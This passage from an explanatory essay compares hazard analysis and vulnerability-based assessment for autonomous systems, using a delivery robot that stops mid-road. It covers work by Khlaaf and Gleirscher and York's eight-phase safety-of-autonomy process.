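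In one of Khlaaf's examples, a model for detecting skin cancer was trained on too few images of darker skin, so it may misclassify a cancer as harmless. In another, a calculation error in a self-driving car's planning software spreads to its speed limit and causes uncontrolled acceleration. A list of possible attacks could omit both hazards.

For the robot, combining "cameras" with "remote operator" could prompt someone to ask what happens if glare stops a robot while its operator is busy. But the list of users and agents has no separate entry for bystanders, the people most at risk. It also lacks the weather and road conditions central to the automotive version. Khlaaf encourages organisations to add their own categories, and the delivery company would need to add these.

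The number of combinations is also a problem, because taking one entry from each of Khlaaf's lists of users, vectors, characteristics and assets gives more than 30,000 for a single application. Most would be irrelevant, but a team that skipped those that looked irrelevant might miss an important one. The grid also requires a likelihood for every hazard, and Khlaaf leaves how to estimate this for AI to future research.

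A defined domain is still valuable because it changes what the company has to prove. Gleirscher distinguishes between identifying dangerous situations one by one and treating every situation as unsafe until shown otherwise. Under the second approach, a robot with dazzled cameras in the middle of a road would count as unsafe even if nobody had anticipated that situation. Gleirscher prefers the first approach because the second can be too restrictive, and a delivery robot that needed proof of safety for every situation might never be able to operate.

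### Whether a broader sense of vulnerability answers the objection

A proponent of vulnerability-based assessment can reply that Khlaaf's objection applies only to the security sense of "vulnerability". The senses used in risk science, disaster research and human factors all include harm to bystanders, so the robot's low profile and the operator's queue are vulnerabilities even if nobody attacks.

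This is a good answer as far as definitions go. Khlaaf's first four steps do not rule out an assessment in the broad sense, because such an assessment can look at harm the system does to others.

The broader definition answers Khlaaf's objection less well in practice, because many tools for finding vulnerabilities come from security and the definition doesn't change what they measure. The objection still applies to a company that adopts the broader definition but buys a security tool. The score for humanoid robots, for example, is based on 39 attacks, so a robot could score 100% and still stop in front of a motorcycle.

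The broad definition of vulnerability also doesn't identify the event that could cause harm. Suppose the robots work perfectly and become so popular that dozens of them fill a narrow pavement and force pedestrians into the road. The pedestrians are in danger even though nothing has failed and nobody has attacked the robots. Assessors can ask who is vulnerable to a crowded pavement only after someone has recognised that successful deliveries can cause harm, and that requires a hazard analysis that includes normal operation.

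The reply therefore shows that vulnerability-based assessment can contribute to a safety argument, but not that it can replace hazard analysis.

### York's approach to the safety of autonomy

Researchers at the University of York combine several of these methods in one process. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, argue that established safety engineering still applies to autonomous systems but needs additions, especially where machine learning handles perception or decisions. Their process has eight phases, which developers repeat as the design changes:

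1. Define the operating context.
2. Identify hazardous scenarios.
3. Describe how the system will stay safe, both normally and when something goes wrong.
4. Set safety requirements.
5. Check the design against them.
6. Analyse failures from the bottom up, including FMEA and errors by learned components.
7. Plan for situations outside the intended context.
8. Verify the whole system through tests and simulation.

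Each phase produces evidence for a safety case. The second phase considers one scenario at a time because McDermid and colleagues consider it unrealistic to identify all the hazards of a complex setting at once. They acknowledge that it is hard to know when there are enough scenarios.

They also separate errors of understanding, where the system has a wrong picture of its surroundings, from errors of decision, where it would decide badly even with a perfect picture. The stopped robot has both problems. Glare prevented it from seeing the far lane, but the rule would have made it stop there even if it had known exactly where it was. A better camera would make such stops less common but would not correct the decision.

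The third phase would also require the company to specify what a robot should do if it becomes unsure halfway across, and in doing so someone might notice that the kerb rule doesn't work there. The operator's workload needs separate attention. McDermid and colleagues believe that systems with shared control may be riskier than more autonomous ones because supervision and handovers are difficult. They recommend analysing how people and machines divide the work, which they describe as a future enhancement.

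Developers have more experience with the part of the approach that covers machine learning than with the eight-phase process for whole systems. One project used the machine learning part for software that detects wildfires from a satellite, and an independent team used it for a car's emergency braking system for pedestrians. These projects show that other developers can follow the guidance, but they don't show that it prevents more accidents than another method would. McDermid and colleagues say that their approach, like current standards, is not precise about how much evidence a safety case needs. The delivery company would therefore have to decide for itself how many mid-road stops to simulate before it returned the robots to service.
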